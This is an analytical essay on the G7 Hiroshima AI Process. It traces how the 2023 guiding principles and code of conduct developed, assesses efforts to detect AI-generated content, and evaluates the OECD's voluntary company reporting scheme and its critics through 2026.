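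Several of these principles would be hard to break. For example, a company that spends slightly more on safety research than it did last year can reasonably claim to prioritize it.

The ministers also wrote that "different jurisdictions may take a unique approach to those guiding principles", whether through laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination. This meant that no member had to change course. The EU could continue with its AI Act and Japan with its guidelines, and both could claim to be applying the same principles. Without a clause like this, the ministers probably could not have agreed on a list within four months of the Hiroshima summit.

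The clause left open most of what a company with customers in several countries would want to know. The statement does not oblige a European regulator to accept a developer's model tests because they satisfied Japanese officials. The ministers also set no minimum, so a government that only published the principles could arguably call that its "unique approach".

### The draft and the survey

Disinformation was the only risk that every respondent to the questionnaire had named, and the September draft addressed it better than any other. It was the main reason for marking AI-generated content, and the ministers also planned joint research on it. However, marking helps only when the developer cooperates, and people who set out to deceive can choose a system that doesn't mark its output.

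None of the ten principles mentions intellectual property, although most respondents had named it, and the ministers promised only to "continue to consider" it. They made the same promise about data protection, and the list mentions privacy only in the phrase about privacy policies. The principles also omit fairness, which the ministers had named as a key concern a page earlier.

One likely reason for omitting copyright is that members' laws conflicted. Another is that the drafters seem to have started from the American companies' July commitments to the White House, which did not cover creators' copyright. Each of the eight commitments has a counterpart among the ten draft principles, and some of the wording is almost identical, including the phrases "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" and "insider threat safeguards". The other two principles concern risk management plans and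 technical standards.

### The October principles and the December framework

On 30 October 2023 the G7 leaders welcomed a finished set of principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. Their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) refers to the ministers' September text, on which they were partly building.

Ten of the eleven principles in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* expand on those in the September draft. Testing should now involve independent outsiders as well as the developer's staff. Developers should watch for incidents and patterns of misuse after release, and publish a report on every significant new system. The principle on marking content is slightly weaker because it now applies only "where technically feasible". The clause on unique approaches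 now covers "implementing" the principles, which makes it harder for a government to argue that it may choose among them.

The eleventh principle, which is new, is that developers should "implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property". The explanation underneath gives little detail. It encourages developers to manage the quality of their data to reduce harmful bias, supports "appropriate transparency" about training data, and states that developers should obey the law.

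The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has the same eleven headings, with more detail. On privacy, it suggests training techniques that protect personal data, and testing or adjusting models so that they don't reveal confidential information. On copyright, it encourages "appropriate safeguards" to respect creators' rights, but leaves national law to determine whether a developer needs permission to train on a novel, has to pay for it, or must leave it out if the novelist objects.

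| Members' concern | September draft | October principles and code |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Marks on AI content; joint research | Marks where feasible; a risk to test for |
| Intellectual property | Further consideration | Voluntary safeguards, including for copyright |
| Privacy | Privacy policies; further consideration | Voluntary safeguards; a risk to test for |
| Bias and discrimination | No specific principle | Better training data; a risk to test for |

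The new principle therefore fills the gap on privacy reasonably well for a voluntary text, but it does little more than mention copyright.

The code also covers dangers that were not among the leading risks in the survey. Under the code, developers should consider whether a model could help people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help them carry out cyberattacks, or make copies of itself. These items also closely follow the White House commitments.

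The OECD says that its report "helped inform and structure" the G7's discussions, and the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) acknowledged it on 1 December as an important "input" to the discussions on the principles and the code. Neither is a neutral judge, but these modest claims are probably true. The best evidence is that the only principle added between September and October dealt with intellectual property and privacy, the two concerns that most respondents had named and the draft had neglected. But the addition may have other explanations. The leaders had put intellectual property on their own list in May, before anyone filled in the questionnaire, and the G7's privacy regulators had issued their statement in June. The survey probably helped to keep both subjects on the agenda, but much of the text's wording and most of its structure came from elsewhere.

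In December the ministers combined the OECD's report, the principles, the code and the joint projects into a Comprehensive Policy Framework. They extended the eleven principles to everyone involved with AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth, which encourages people to improve their own and others' digital skills, including their understanding of how AI can spread disinformation. The ministers called the outcome the "first successful international framework" of its kind. That was premature, because there was not yet any way to check whether companies followed the code. In their work plan for 2024, the ministers promised to propose ways to do so.

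### Detecting AI-made content

The ministers named only one of the projects that members had suggested in the survey, the research on detecting AI-generated falsehoods. They also welcomed plans for a Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI, a scheme for proposing and testing ideas for countering disinformation. By December the OECD and GPAI were working on it with UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

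The G7's digital ministers next discussed detection at any length in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they planned further talks between national experts on how to detect synthetic content. They said these talks might also help improve France's "Meta-detector", an open-source tool that runs several detectors on the same item so that users can compare the results.

Combining detectors can help a good deal if they make different mistakes. If three detectors each wrongly flag 10% of genuine photographs, and their errors are independent, a majority vote would wrongly flag only 2.8%. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because detectors trained on similar images tend to fail on the same ones.

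Even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would not reliably identify disinformation. It would pass a genuine photograph of a flood with the wrong date in the caption and flag a harmless AI illustration in a school textbook. The ministers may have recognised this. They did not use the word "disinformation" in their 2026 declaration, and wrote instead about people using AI-generated content "to deceive and defraud". They also did not mention the Global Challenge. Almost three years after the first statement, the results they could cite were a series of expert talks and a tool built by one member.

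### What companies have reported

The G7 made more progress on monitoring the code. Its ministers took up the task at Trento in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and the OECD drafted a set of questions for companies. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested the draft between July and September, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions, mostly open-ended, on subjects such as risk evaluation, security and the marking of AI content. Organisations answer voluntarily, and the OECD publishes the answers.

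The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, analyses reports from the first 20 organisations, which included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as hiring testers to attack their own systems. The larger technology firms were generally ahead, particularly on risks to society as a whole. But watermarks and similar tools "remain limited beyond some large firms", according to an OECD press release (2025). This is disappointing because the principle covering these tools dealt most directly with members' unanimous concern.

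The favourable part deserves somewhat less weight because the organisations had volunteered, and so were probably more careful than average, and because the OECD relied on their own descriptions of what they did.

An independent review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. (HAIP is the Hiroshima AI Process.) The researchers examined the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and interviewed some of those involved. They found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results, and often did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. They tended to say they had policies on privacy without explaining what those policies required.

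Participation was also uneven. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None was from the United Kingdom, France or Italy, although Italy had led the work on the reporting scheme. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the questions had answered them.

The OECD launched a revised version in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has separate tracks for companies that build models, companies that build applications and companies that use them, and some questions now have tick boxes as well as space for written answers. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Anthropic, which had both reported in 2025, were not on the list, though an organisation can report without pledging first.

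By the end of September, organisations had submitted 31 reports, compared with 25 in all of 2025, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. This was still well below the number of pledges. The OECD first asked organisations that wanted to be in its next analysis to report by 1 September, but has since moved the deadline to 15 January 2027.

Figures are easier to extract from the new format than from the 2025 reports, which were essays of between 9 and 60 pages. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often by operating other software. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight described assessments that cover the model and also the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

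### Whether voluntary reports are worth having

The main criticism of everything that followed the September statement is that it binds no one. A company can ignore the code, or endorse it and then write its own account of how well it is doing. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, call the reporting scheme "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". Their own study gives some reason to worry about what companies leave out when they choose what to disclose. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in that sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. (OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, because they were not listed companies.)

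Common questions made companies' practices only partly comparable in 2025. The usual defence of these questions is that comparison lets customers, investors and regulators see who is lagging behind. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* acknowledges that comparison was "sometimes limited", and some companies wrote about a particular model while others described the whole firm. The tick boxes should help. But participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they said it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that hides it. Still, it is awkward to defend the scheme as a means of comparison when the companies in it do not want readers to judge who is lagging.

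Voluntary reports may be more useful alongside binding law than as a substitute for it. The French safety group CeSIA compared the revised questions with the EU's AI Act and its code for general-purpose models, and published the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. It found that 80% of the questions touch on EU requirements. Of these, 58% align strongly or partly with the requirements, or a little under half of all the questions. A company that has already done the work for European regulators can therefore reuse some of it in its public report.

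Saeri and colleagues draw on climate reporting, the most encouraging precedent. Companies first disclosed their emissions voluntarily and inconsistently, then adopted a common format, and governments later made reporting compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to European peers. But the law required those reports, so the cut is not evidence that voluntary reports change what companies do. In Paris the G7's ministers praised the revised scheme and called for more organisations to join. They did not propose to make reporting compulsory or to have anyone check the answers.
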